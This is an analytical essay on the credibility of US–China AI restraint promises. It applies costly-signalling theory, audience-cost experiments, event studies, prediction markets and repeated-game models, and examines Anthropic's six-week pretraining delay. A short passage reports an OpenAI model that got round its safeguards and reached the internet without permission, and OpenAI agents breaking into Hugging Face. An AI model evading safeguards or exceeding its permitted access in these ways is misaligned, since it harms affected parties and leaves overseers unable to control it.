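Arms races create a further difficulty, because being believed may be worth more to the cheat. If the payoffs from the two games described earlier are treated as amounts, a sincere state with the coordination payoffs moves from 1 to 3 when its rival trusts it and both restrain, a gain of 2. A state with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that plans to race moves from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. An act that lowers both states' payoffs equally cannot distinguish them, because any reduction large enough to deter the racer would deter the sincere state first. The act could distinguish them if it reduced the racer's payoff by more, for example by 5 compared with 1 for the sincere state.

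When a government gives up something it would need only if it were racing, that is evidence that it isn't. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), explained the end of the Cold War partly through such gestures. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years. He also said it would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and pull back units that specialised in assault river crossings. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks and river-crossing units, but one that only meant to defend itself could spare them. Western governments could also check by satellite whether they left.

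Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline had made retrenchment hard for Moscow to avoid. If so, a hostile leader who was short of money might have made similar cuts, and the West should have read less into them. This is a good objection to treating the cut of 500,000 troops as a sign of peaceful intent. It is less convincing for the withdrawal of river-crossing units, since a government that only needed to save money could have cut something else.

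### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make its commitments credible. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it can't recover, as when it builds a base or moves troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, so it loses nothing if it keeps its promise. In Fearon's model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely because they can no longer back down without suffering for it.

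Fearon distinguished sunk costs from tied hands when writing about threats, but the distinction matters just as much for promises of restraint. A sunk cost, which a government bears whether or not it keeps its promise, is evidence of what the government wants today. Only tied hands, meaning a penalty for breaking the promise, can solve a commitment problem, and only if the penalty is large enough.

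Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer gains strength by giving up the freedom to concede. He imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. The bet works because it is visible, enforceable and hard to undo. Governments find such bets difficult to arrange because they would usually have to enforce the penalty against themselves. A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order, and an international inspector with the right to publish is harder to silence than a national one, but neither binds a state the way a court binds a house buyer.

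### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

Political scientists have looked mainly to audience costs to tie leaders' hands. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for breaking a public promise. If voters punish a leader who backs down, a public statement is no longer cheap talk.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz used survey experiments to test whether the public penalises leaders for empty threats. More than 1,100 American adults read about a country that had invaded a neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out from the start. In another, the president said the American military would push the invaders back, then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, so any difference in opinion came from the empty threat. About 49% disapproved of the president who made the threat, compared with about 33%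 for the one who stayed out. The penalty grew when the president had gone further before backing down.

That 16-point gap is large for opinion research, but it comes from a scenario in which both the threat and the failure to act on it were perfectly clear. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined historical crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that leaders seldom speak so plainly, because they want to keep their options open. They also found that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches earlier statements, and that authoritarian opponents often ignore domestic audience costs altogether. Their objection applies well to AI agreements, since a leader who promises that a human will be "involved" in "major" operations can deny almost any breach.

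Leaders may lose less support for breaking a promise of restraint than for failing to carry out a threat. Jack Levy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). A president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in lost support, but less than one who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that a president who cites new information loses less support for a reversal. A government that resumed a forbidden training run could easily say that intelligence had shown the other side cheating. Much of that intelligence would be secret, so voters would have little evidence for checking the claim.

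Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that autocracies can also tie their hands like this, which once seemed possible only for democracies. An autocrat faces an audience if other elites can act together to remove the leader, and if foreigners can see that they might. Weeks found that most kinds of autocracy could make threats about as credibly as democracies. The clearest exceptions were personalist regimes, in which elites depend on the ruler for their positions. Chinese party elites once had some ability to discipline a leader, but Xi Jinping has concentrated so much power that outsiders should not rely much on it now.

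Chinese public opinion may also matter. In two survey experiments reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that respondents in China disapproved more of their government's inaction when it had explicitly threatened force, but approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found in *Can China Back Down?* (2018) that leaders could reduce public disapproval of a retreat by presenting it as consistent with China's peaceful character.

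All of these experiments concern territory and military force, and respondents knew that their leaders had backed down. The public might never learn of a breach of an AI agreement, and in China the government also controls much of what people hear about it. Audience costs can make an AI promise more credible if its wording is exact and a breach would be obvious. Few of the promises Washington and Beijing have made so far meet both conditions.

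### Applying the test to AI

Governments and companies have several acts available that cost more than a statement. The table sets out three of them.

| Act | What a racer would lose | How a racer could fake it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a data centre to foreign visitors | Secrecy about the work done there | Show a site it does not need | The visit, but not the sites the host kept closed |
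| Halting a training run | Time, and the use of chips it had set aside | Announce a gap that was already in the schedule, or move the chips to other work | Very little without access to the developer |
| Loosening export licences for AI chips | Part of its rival's handicap in hardware | License only chips it considers obsolete | The published rule and, later, the deliveries |

When a state opens a data centre to visitors, they learn the most if they choose the site. A state with nothing to hide loses some commercial secrets whoever chooses, but a state with one forbidden project can no longer steer the visitors away from it.

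The advantages of export licences are that anyone can read the rule and a country cannot recall chips it has delivered. But chip sales are profitable, and a government that wanted only the revenue would also loosen the rules, so a foreign observer should look at which chips it releases and what it gives up by releasing them. Washington's tightening of chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting was a costly act in the opposite direction.

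Of the three, halting a training run is the closest to what a promise of restraint would require and the hardest to judge from outside. A recent case from a private company shows why.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one.

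Until then, much of the evidence available to outsiders was what Anthropic said. Earlier in 2026, the company called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said this was not "a genuine call to slow down". A company that wanted to keep racing could have made the same call without giving anything up. The delay deserves more attention because Anthropic did give something up.

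How much Anthropic gave up by delaying a large training run for six weeks is in dispute. Amodei's essay called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thought a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed only one large run and did not stop its research.

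In the same model, the 14-day wait matters more. If it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Any error in the model would affect both sets of estimates, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

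But the wait is mostly a promise. It will put Anthropic at a disadvantage each time the company has a new model and a reason to use it at once, and Anthropic has called the wait an experiment. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, a difference BNN Bloomberg attributed to competition and pressure from investors. That difference gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic is willing to give up while its rivals make no matching promise.

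These estimates measure when certain capabilities will exist, not how much the delay harms Anthropic, which could lose revenue or its lead even if the wider field reached the same capabilities a few days late. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose roughly 7% at the open after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a heavy loss. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may be the better signal, because they benefit a company that cares about safety but take needed staff away from one that only wants to build faster.

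Companies that cared little about restraint might have done the same for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how responsible practices attract recruits and can win over customers and the press. An insincere company would get these benefits too. Anthropic also had critics to answer. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

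A company might also delay training because of an emergency. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Almost any company would stop after such an incident, so stopping reveals little about its preferences. Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of restraint than either of OpenAI's pauses, but he could have said it whether or not it was true.

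Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay happened at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time for later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, since many employees would know and some care a great deal about safety, but even they would not see a natural gap in the schedule as fraud.

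Published records of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, may provide better evidence. OpenAI published its record in November and proposed that companies use such figures to set common limits. Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Labs rarely share this data, so each company gave up a little secrecy. A long enough series could show whether a pause interrupted the trend. It would miss some progress because, as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could halt pretraining and keep improving its models in the second stage while its loss curve stayed flat.

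The figures also come from the companies themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. A company that withholds its results then looks suspicious, because one with good results would want to show them. Independent evaluators inside the companies could bring loss figures closer to verifiable disclosure by certifying them. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are better placed than anyone outside to say whether a planned run really stopped.

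Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

The delay should arguably shift opinion somewhat. Suppose an observer gave even odds that Anthropic would accept a serious competitive loss for safety, and thought a company willing to do so was twice as likely to announce this delay as one that was not. The observer's estimate would then rise from 50% to 67%. A larger increase would be justified if an evaluator confirmed that Anthropic had cancelled a scheduled run, or if Anthropic extended the delay into the spring while rivals trained.

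After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for more than one-off gestures, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". One company's restraint is also weak evidence about its government. Beijing could take the delay as evidence about Anthropic, but Washington did not order it and could not have promised it. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". Such a pause would be a much stronger signal because the United States would be risking its lead, but that risk also makes it much less likely. According to Fudan University's account of one proposal for a collective pause, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so the plan has every leading laboratory stop together and lets each check the others.

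## Reading the reaction of financial and prediction markets

Traders who misjudge an announcement lose money, so they have more reason than most commentators to judge it carefully, and prices after a summit reflect their judgment. But traders mostly work from the same texts and interviews as everyone else, so prices are not independent evidence that a promise is sincere. An observer who has already changed their view because of an announcement should not count the same news again when shares rise on it.

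### How an event study works

A share that rises on the day of a summit might have risen anyway. An event study is a method that measures how far a price moved on a piece of news beyond what the general market explains. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual steps:

1. Choose the event window, the days over which to measure the reaction. It normally includes the day after the announcement, because news often comes out when the exchange has closed.
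2. Estimate the normal return, meaning the return to expect if there had been no news. The common "market model" looks at an earlier period, such as the previous 120 trading days, and fits a line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The slope of the line is the share's beta.
3. Subtract the normal return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Test whether the remainder is larger than the share's ordinary noise.

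Suppose a chip share with a beta of 1.5 rises 4% on a day when the market rises 2%. Its normal return is 1.5 × 2%, or 3% (the line's constant is close to zero for daily returns), so its abnormal return is 1%. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, the share will have an abnormal return of at least 1%, up or down, on about six days in ten, so the 1% is no evidence of a reaction. It would have to be about 4% to pass the usual 5% significance test.

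Researchers reduce this noise by averaging many events. MacKinlay's example uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. With 16 separate announcements and an average reaction of 1%, the standard error would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and the result would just be statistically significant. Washington and Beijing have made only a handful of AI announcements since 2024, and their contents differ, so researchers have little to average. Adding more chip companies on the same day helps less than it seems to, because their shares tend to move together.

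A longer window captures leaks and traders' later reassessments, but it also includes more unrelated news. If daily noise is 2%, five-day noise is about 4.5%.

Choosing a benchmark is difficult for AI. Suppose AI companies make up 40% of the market index and an announcement lifts all their shares by 2%. That alone raises the index by 0.8%. The model then counts 1.2 percentage points of the chip share's 2% gain as normal, leaving only 0.8 points as the measured reaction. An index that excludes AI companies would be a better benchmark.

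### From a price to a probability

An observer who knows what a share would be worth in each outcome can turn its price into a probability. Suppose a share is worth 110 with a lasting deal and 100 without one. If traders give a lasting deal the probability *p*, the share should trade at

110*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (price − 100) / 10.

If a share would be worth 100 without a lasting deal and 110 with one, a price of 102 implies a 20% probability of a lasting deal, and a price of 105 implies 50%. If the share rises from 102 to 105 on the announcement, after adjusting for the general market, traders' estimate of that probability has risen by 30 percentage points.

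This method is weak because nobody observes the two end values. If a lasting deal made the share worth 120, the same prices would imply that the probability of a lasting deal rose from 10% to 25%. The announcement can also change the end values. If the published terms raised the share's value under a lasting deal from 110 to 125, the move to 105 would imply no change in belief, because the price would be a fifth of the way from the lower end value to the higher one both before and after the announcement.

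The formula also assumes that only two outcomes are possible and that traders do not want extra reward for bearing risk. Traders usually do want that reward, so a share that would fall in a crisis, when investors can least afford the loss, trades below its average payoff. Its price therefore understates the chance of the good outcome.

Prices react only to surprises. Suppose a share would be worth 100 without a lasting deal and 110 with one. If traders put the chance of a lasting deal at 80% before a summit, the share would already trade at 108, and complete certainty would add only 2. A small move after an announcement that was signalled well in advance may mean that traders expected the deal rather than doubted it.

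These problems are smaller when the payoffs are fixed in advance. On 12 November 2026, market prices implied a chance of about 91% that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates by a quarter point in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The effect of a lasting AI agreement on a chip company's profits can't be specified as precisely as a quarter-point rise.

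### What peace and tariff announcements did to prices

*Asset Market Perspectives on the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* (Zussman, Zussman and Nielsen, 2008) reversed the usual order of an event study by using Israeli and Palestinian asset prices since the late 1980s to locate the turning points in the conflict. The Oslo accords of 1993 and the Road Map plan of 2003 raised prices substantially on both sides, while the outbreak of the Intifada in 2000 lowered them significantly. Prices also rose when politicians who favoured a negotiated settlement did well.

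Using price movements to identify the dates makes it harder for researchers to choose only the events that suit their argument. The rises are good evidence that investors became more hopeful, but they would have been a poor forecast of peace, because neither Oslo nor the Road Map ended the conflict.

The Basque separatist group ETA announced a truce in September 1998, and the Spanish government responded with deep scepticism. At first, shares in companies with strong Basque ties did no better than other Spanish shares. In October and early November, the prime minister offered changes in the treatment of ETA prisoners and the government authorised contacts with the group. Over 22 trading sessions in that period, the Basque shares gained about 10% relative to the others, after allowing for general market factors. They lost about 11% over 66 sessions in 1999 as the peace process collapsed. Investors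 seem to have waited for the government to act before putting much value on the truce.

Peace can also lower the share prices of some companies. Guidolin and La Ferrara (2007), in *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not. Is Conflict Bad for Private Firms?*, studied how diamond companies' share prices reacted to the death in 2002 of the Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi, which led to the end of the civil war. Companies with Angolan concessions had an abnormal return of −4% that day, while similar companies elsewhere showed no effect. Duarte, in a summary of the study for Harvard Kennedy School, reports a cumulative fall of 7% over the next three days and larger losses for companies with more of their assets in Angola.

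Guidolin and La Ferrara's explanation is that the war had kept competitors out and weakened the government's bargaining position over licences. Investors were probably marking the companies down because they believed in the peace, but an observer who assumed that peace must be good for shares would have concluded that they doubted it. A rise in share prices can be misleading too. Across 101 conflicts between 1971 and 2004, Guidolin and La Ferrara found that stock markets on average rose when fighting broke out. Todesco's *Something Skyrockets. The Markets' Reaction to War* attributes this to relief that the uncertainty was over.

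The closest precedent for a US–China AI agreement is the trade war. *Trade Protection, Stock Market Returns, and Welfare* (Amiti, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven tariff announcements by the two governments in 2018 and 2019, using a one-day window. The US market fell on nine of the eleven days and by 11.5% in total, a loss of $4.2 trillion. The Chinese market fell by 20.6% in total. In a test of whether chance could explain the US decline, fewer than 0.01% of a million random draws of eleven days from 2017 to 2019 produced a larger total fall.

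They also found that prices were flat in the days before the announcements and did not recover in the days after. The companies whose shares fell most went on to have weaker profits, sales and investment. This is unusually strong evidence that traders understood the news and did not merely panic.

But Amiti and colleagues counted only announcements of tariffs that later took effect. No one could have known at the time which ones those would be, so the study does not show that traders can tell which announcements will be carried out. Its comparison with Trump's tweets about trade and China is more useful on that question. The tweets barely moved the market unless they coincided with news of concrete tariff changes, and the same was true of executive actions against China that did not involve tariffs. An agreement to hold talks on AI is more like those tweets and actions than like a tariff.

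The US index may also be a poor measure of the market reaction. *Do words hurt more than actions?* (Ferrari Minesso, Kurcz and Pagliari, 2022) used machine learning to measure US–China trade tension. It found that rising tension lowered share indices and exchange rates in China and emerging markets but left US markets largely unaffected, apart from companies exposed to China.

### Oil and the Iran deal of June 2026

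The US–Iran talks of 2026 offer a clearer test than any AI announcement, because a deal should move oil prices in one direction. The war had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so a deal that reopened the strait would increase the supply of oil and lower its price.

On Thursday 11 June, crude oil plunged after Trump withdrew his orders to attack Iran, reversing the previous day's surge (*Crude Oil Plummets As Trump Confirms Iran Signing A Peace Deal*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced a "great settlement" to end the war. Iran's foreign ministry denied it, but oil still fell (*Oil Plunges Despite Iran Denying Trump's Claim Of Reaching Deal*, 2026). On Monday 15 June, after Trump announced a preliminary agreement, the US benchmark, West Texas Intermediate, dropped more than 5% to its lowest level since early March (Revell, *Oil prices plunge to lowest levels since early March*,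 2026). Prices slipped again when Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a deal (Euronews, *Oil sinks further as US and Iran strike deal to end war*, 18 June 2026).

The deal did not hold, and fighting resumed. Both West Texas Intermediate and Brent, the international benchmark, rose more than 20% in July, according to Ammon News' *Oil tumbles as Trump cancels attack on Iran to reach nuclear deal* (2026). Late on Saturday 1 August, Trump said he was holding off on a fresh attack in the hope of a quick deal, and in early trading on Monday 3 August, Brent fell $4.49, or 5.1%, to $83.44. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, wondered whether the week would be a "rinse and repeat" of the one before, with hopes of a deal collapsing. Xinhua reported that Brent was at $95.82 by 12 November, after a post by Trump dampened the prospects of an early deal.

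Traders were right to give the Iranian denial little weight, since the two presidents signed within a week. But oil prices fell after the claim, the denial, the preliminary agreement and the signature, so the direction of the price didn't show how far the talks had progressed. It didn't predict the events of July either. Traders may still have judged the odds fairly, because a deal with a 60% chance of lasting still has a 40% chance of failing.

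Even when the direction is clear, these prices are hard to convert into a probability. Suppose Brent would cost $70 with the strait reliably open and $95 without a lasting deal. The fall from $87.93 to $83.44 on 3 August then implies that the probability traders gave to a lasting deal rose from 28% to 46%. If Brent would instead cost $110 without a deal, the same fall implies a rise from 55% to 66%. The $95 assumption looks too low in hindsight, as Brent passed that price in November.

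### Why AI shares could move either way

A credible AI agreement could raise or lower chip shares. If traders expected it to limit the training of large models, they would expect laboratories to buy fewer chips. If they saw it as part of an improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing, they might expect looser export controls and more sales in China. Suppose they gave each outcome a 30% chance, and the first would cut a chip company's value by 5% while the second would raise it by 5%. The expected effects would cancel out and the share price would not move, even though traders had taken the agreement seriously.

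Comparing several kinds of company would help to separate these readings, much as Guidolin and La Ferrara compared diamond companies inside and outside Angola.

| Shares | If traders expect limits on training | If traders expect looser chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| US designers of AI chips | Fall | Rise |
| Chinese makers of AI chips | Fall | Fall, because American competitors return |
| Chinese cloud companies | Unclear: slower progress, but less spending | Rise, because better chips become available |
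| Companies that trade with China but have little to do with AI | Little change | Little change, unless traders expect a wider thaw |

Chinese chip makers are in a similar position to the Angolan diamond companies, because export controls protect them from foreign competition. A fall in the chip makers' shares could therefore be a sign that investors believed in the thaw.

Many AI promises would not affect profits at all. The incident channel announced in September costs companies almost nothing and opens no market, so a share in a chip company would be worth about the same whether or not the channel worked. The formula for inferring a probability from the share price divides by the difference between the share's values in those two cases, so it can't be used when they are equal. A flat price after such an announcement is therefore not evidence that traders think it insincere.

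### The Washington and Shenzhen announcements

Neither of the autumn's AI announcements allows a clean measurement of the market reaction. Both September texts came out after New York's Friday close, so traders there could not respond until Monday 28 September, after a weekend of other news. The Chinese text also listed AI as just one of eight outcomes, so an event study of that Monday would measure the reaction to the entire visit. A longer window would run into China's National Day holiday, which closes the mainland exchanges from 1 October.

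The market reaction to the Shenzhen summit is even harder to interpret, because any of several developments could have moved shares. On Thursday 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of SI. The two leaders also discussed about $60 billion of trade that might qualify for lower tariffs, larger Chinese farm purchases, an extension of the trade truce and oil shipments through Hormuz. They then met Russia's Vladimir Putin for talks on nuclear arms and Ukraine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

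Bessent described the military understanding a day later, on Friday, so it at least has a separate date. If he spoke while the exchange was open, minute-by-minute prices would offer the best chance of isolating the reaction to it. But the interview also covered which Nvidia chips China could buy, and that matters far more to Nvidia's profits than the human role in military decisions. Traders in Shanghai could not respond until the following Monday.

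AI shares were also in a sell-off that began well before the summit. On 12 November, Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. According to Xinhua, its shares fell as much as 14% at the open and closed down 4.3%, while two rivals, AMD and Broadcom, rose more than 5%. The S&P 500 fell 0.35%. If Nvidia and AMD each had a beta of 1.5, their abnormal returns that day were about −3.8% and 6.4%. A 1% reaction to a summit would be undetectable among movements of that size. Such days in the estimation period also make the normal return less certain, and the relationship between Nvidia's returns and the market's may have changed after Huang left.

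Washington also tightened its chip controls on the Monday of summit week, and Nvidia was due to report its quarterly results on the Tuesday. In *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, Stan (2026) described the Nvidia affair, the new controls and a series of American technology outages as following Trump to the meeting. After the summit, analysts told CNA that the chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal threatened the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). A fall in chip shares that week could have reflected any of these events, as could a rise if traders had feared something worse.

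### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A $1 contract trading at 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Unlike with a company's shares, traders don't have to estimate what the contract will be worth in each case. The direction of a price change is also easier to interpret, because the contract pays on the agreement itself and not on how the agreement affects a company's profits.

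The wording of a contract can make a prediction market hard to interpret. In March 2025, Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. The two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April, but the contract paid out as "yes", and traders who had correctly bet against a deal by then lost their money. Holders of a digital token settle Polymarket's disputes by voting, and one large holder had cast about a quarter of the votes in this one.

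AI diplomacy in 2026 would have produced similar arguments. The table shows how three possible wordings apply to what the governments had published by the end of November.

| The contract pays if | Result |
|---|---|
| Both governments announce a dialogue on AI | Yes, on the September texts |
| The United States and China sign an AI agreement | Probably no, because they published separate lists and no signed text |
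| Trump and Xi agree to keep humans in control of military AI | Open to dispute, because it rests on Bessent's word |

All three could appear in a headline as the chance of a US–China AI deal. Before quoting a price, an observer should read the full rules, including who decides and which sources count.

Thin trading makes a price less reliable. If only a few thousand dollars are on offer near the current price, one enthusiast can move it by ten points, and others may not find it worthwhile to correct the error. The amount of money needed to move the price is a better guide to its reliability than the total ever bet. Interest rates also distort the prices of long contracts. At a rate of 5%, close to what ten-year US government bonds paid in November, a certain $1 in two years is worth only 91 cents today. Unless the platform pays interest, a contract on whether parties will comply years from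 now will trade below the true probability of compliance.

Few people know how a negotiation is going, and some of those who do may bet on the outcome. In the hours before the Nobel committee named María Corina Machado as the winner of the 2025 Peace Prize, the price of her contract on Polymarket jumped from about 4 cents to more than 70. Insiders' bets are unfair to other traders, but they make the price more informative about whether an announcement is coming. They reveal little about whether the parties will comply, since the negotiators themselves may not know. An official who controls the timing of an announcement can also bet on the date and schedule the announcement to win the bet.

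The most important detail of a prediction market contract is whether it pays on signature or on compliance. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the parties sign costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 only if they sign and then comply for a year costs 15 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 25% chance that the parties will comply for a year if they sign. A headline with only the first price would make the agreement look much more likely to be kept than traders thought it was.

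Contracts on compliance also need someone to find out whether the parties complied. In practice, the rules would probably rely on credible reports of a breach and treat their absence as compliance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one side secretly breaks its promise and, if it does, a 20% chance that anyone reports it in time. The contract then has a 90% chance of paying out, although the promise has only a 50% chance of being kept. When a breach is hard to detect, as with commitments on human involvement in military decisions, a high price may mostly reflect that difficulty.

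### Announcing a deal in order to move prices

The price reaction used to test an announcement can also be one of the motives for making it. A leader who benefits from cheaper fuel or higher share prices has a reason to announce a deal early, and gets part of the benefit even if the deal later fails. Just before the midterm elections in November 2026, Trump publicised a fall of nearly $10 in the price of oil and attributed it to growing expectations that fighting with Iran would not resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Says Oil Prices Fall Nearly $10 Amid Hopes of Iran Deal* (2026). This shows that he thought the fall worth advertising, but not that he had talked up the negotiations to cause it.

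Traders can learn to discount claims that often fail. If a lasting deal would cut the price of oil by $20 and traders expect half of all claimed deals to last, an unexpected claim should lower the price by $10. If repeated disappointments reduce that share to one in five, the same claim should lower the price by only $4. Something similar happened with threats in 2025, when traders began to buy shares after Trump's tariff announcements because they expected him to retreat. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* called this the "TACO" trade, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

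The behaviour of oil traders in 2026 gives the reply weaker support. West Texas Intermediate fell more than 6% on 3 August (Revell, *Oil slides as Trump delays Iran strikes, signals peace talks*, 2026), at least as much as on 15 June, even though the June deal had collapsed in between. The comparison is imperfect because in August Trump had also held off an attack, which reduced the immediate danger whether or not a deal followed, and the price had further to fall after rising in July. Even so, there is little sign that one failure had taught traders to ignore the next claim. They had reason not to ignore it completely, since they would have lost money if the deal had come through.

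Traders also discount announcements from leaders who mean what they say. Amiti and colleagues' results suggest how such leaders might overcome this scepticism. Traders responded to Trump's words about China when concrete tariff changes came with them, so an AI announcement that comes with a published change in export rules should move prices more than a statement that a meeting went well.

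## Working out whether each side would keep the promise

A government can mean a promise when it makes it and still break it once it benefits from doing so. Whether it will benefit depends on how the two sides deal with each other in the months and years after the announcement. If a prisoner's dilemma is played only once, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. When the same two states play repeatedly, a state that races today may lose its rival's restraint tomorrow, and that prospect can be enough to keep both from racing.

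### When restraint can last

Suppose two states play the game once a month. Each restrains itself until it discovers that the other has raced, and from then on both race. Let *T* be the payoff from racing alone (5), *R* the payoff from mutual restraint (3) and *P* the payoff from mutual racing (1).

A payoff next month is worth a fraction, *w*, of the same payoff now. This weight on the future reflects impatience and the chance that nobody will have won the AI race by then. If impatience alone leads a government to value next month's payoff at 99% of the same payoff now, and it sees a 9% chance that somebody will have won by then, its weight is about 0.9 (0.99 × 0.91).

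If the rival discovers a breach after *L* months, the cheat gets *T* for *L* months and *P* in every month after that. A state that complies gets *R* every month. Adding up the two streams shows that complying is at least as good as cheating when

*w*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is the monthly gain from cheating, and the bottom is how much the cheat's monthly payoff falls once its rival finds out. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is one half. Restraint can last with a detection lag of up to six months, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, just above one half, and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, just below it. Over the whole future, complying is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-month lag and 30.9 with a seven-month lag.

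Meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two states will still race if each expects the other to. The punishment also hurts the state that imposes it, which gets 1 a month instead of 3. After a breach, both governments would gain by forgiving it and starting again, but a state that expects to be forgiven is less deterred from cheating.

The table shows how the longest tolerable lag changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

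| What changes | Value that *w*ᴸ must reach | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 6 months |
| The weight on the future falls to 0.8 | 0.50 | 3 months |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 | 2 months |
| The cheat still gets 2.5 a month after discovery | 0.80 | 2 months |
| The cheat still gets 3 or more a month after discovery | 1 or more | None |

Fast AI progress could bring the end of the contest nearer, which would lower the weight each side puts on the future. It could also raise the value of each month a side spends alone in the lead. Together, these changes would weaken the incentive to keep the promise more than either change in the table does alone.

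A lead that the other side can't fully close is a more basic problem. If a head start still gives the cheating government at least 3 a month after discovery, it is no worse off from then on than if it had complied. A more patient government then has more reason to cheat, because it values a permanent lead more. Inspection helps only if it exposes the breach while the other side can still catch up.

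### How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Gan uses the model to test whether either country would do better by advancing in secret.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. Inspectors discover secret advances at random, at a rate that depends on how much monitoring the two countries pay for. If they discover one in time, the honest country restarts its own programme and the cheat ends up with 1.0.

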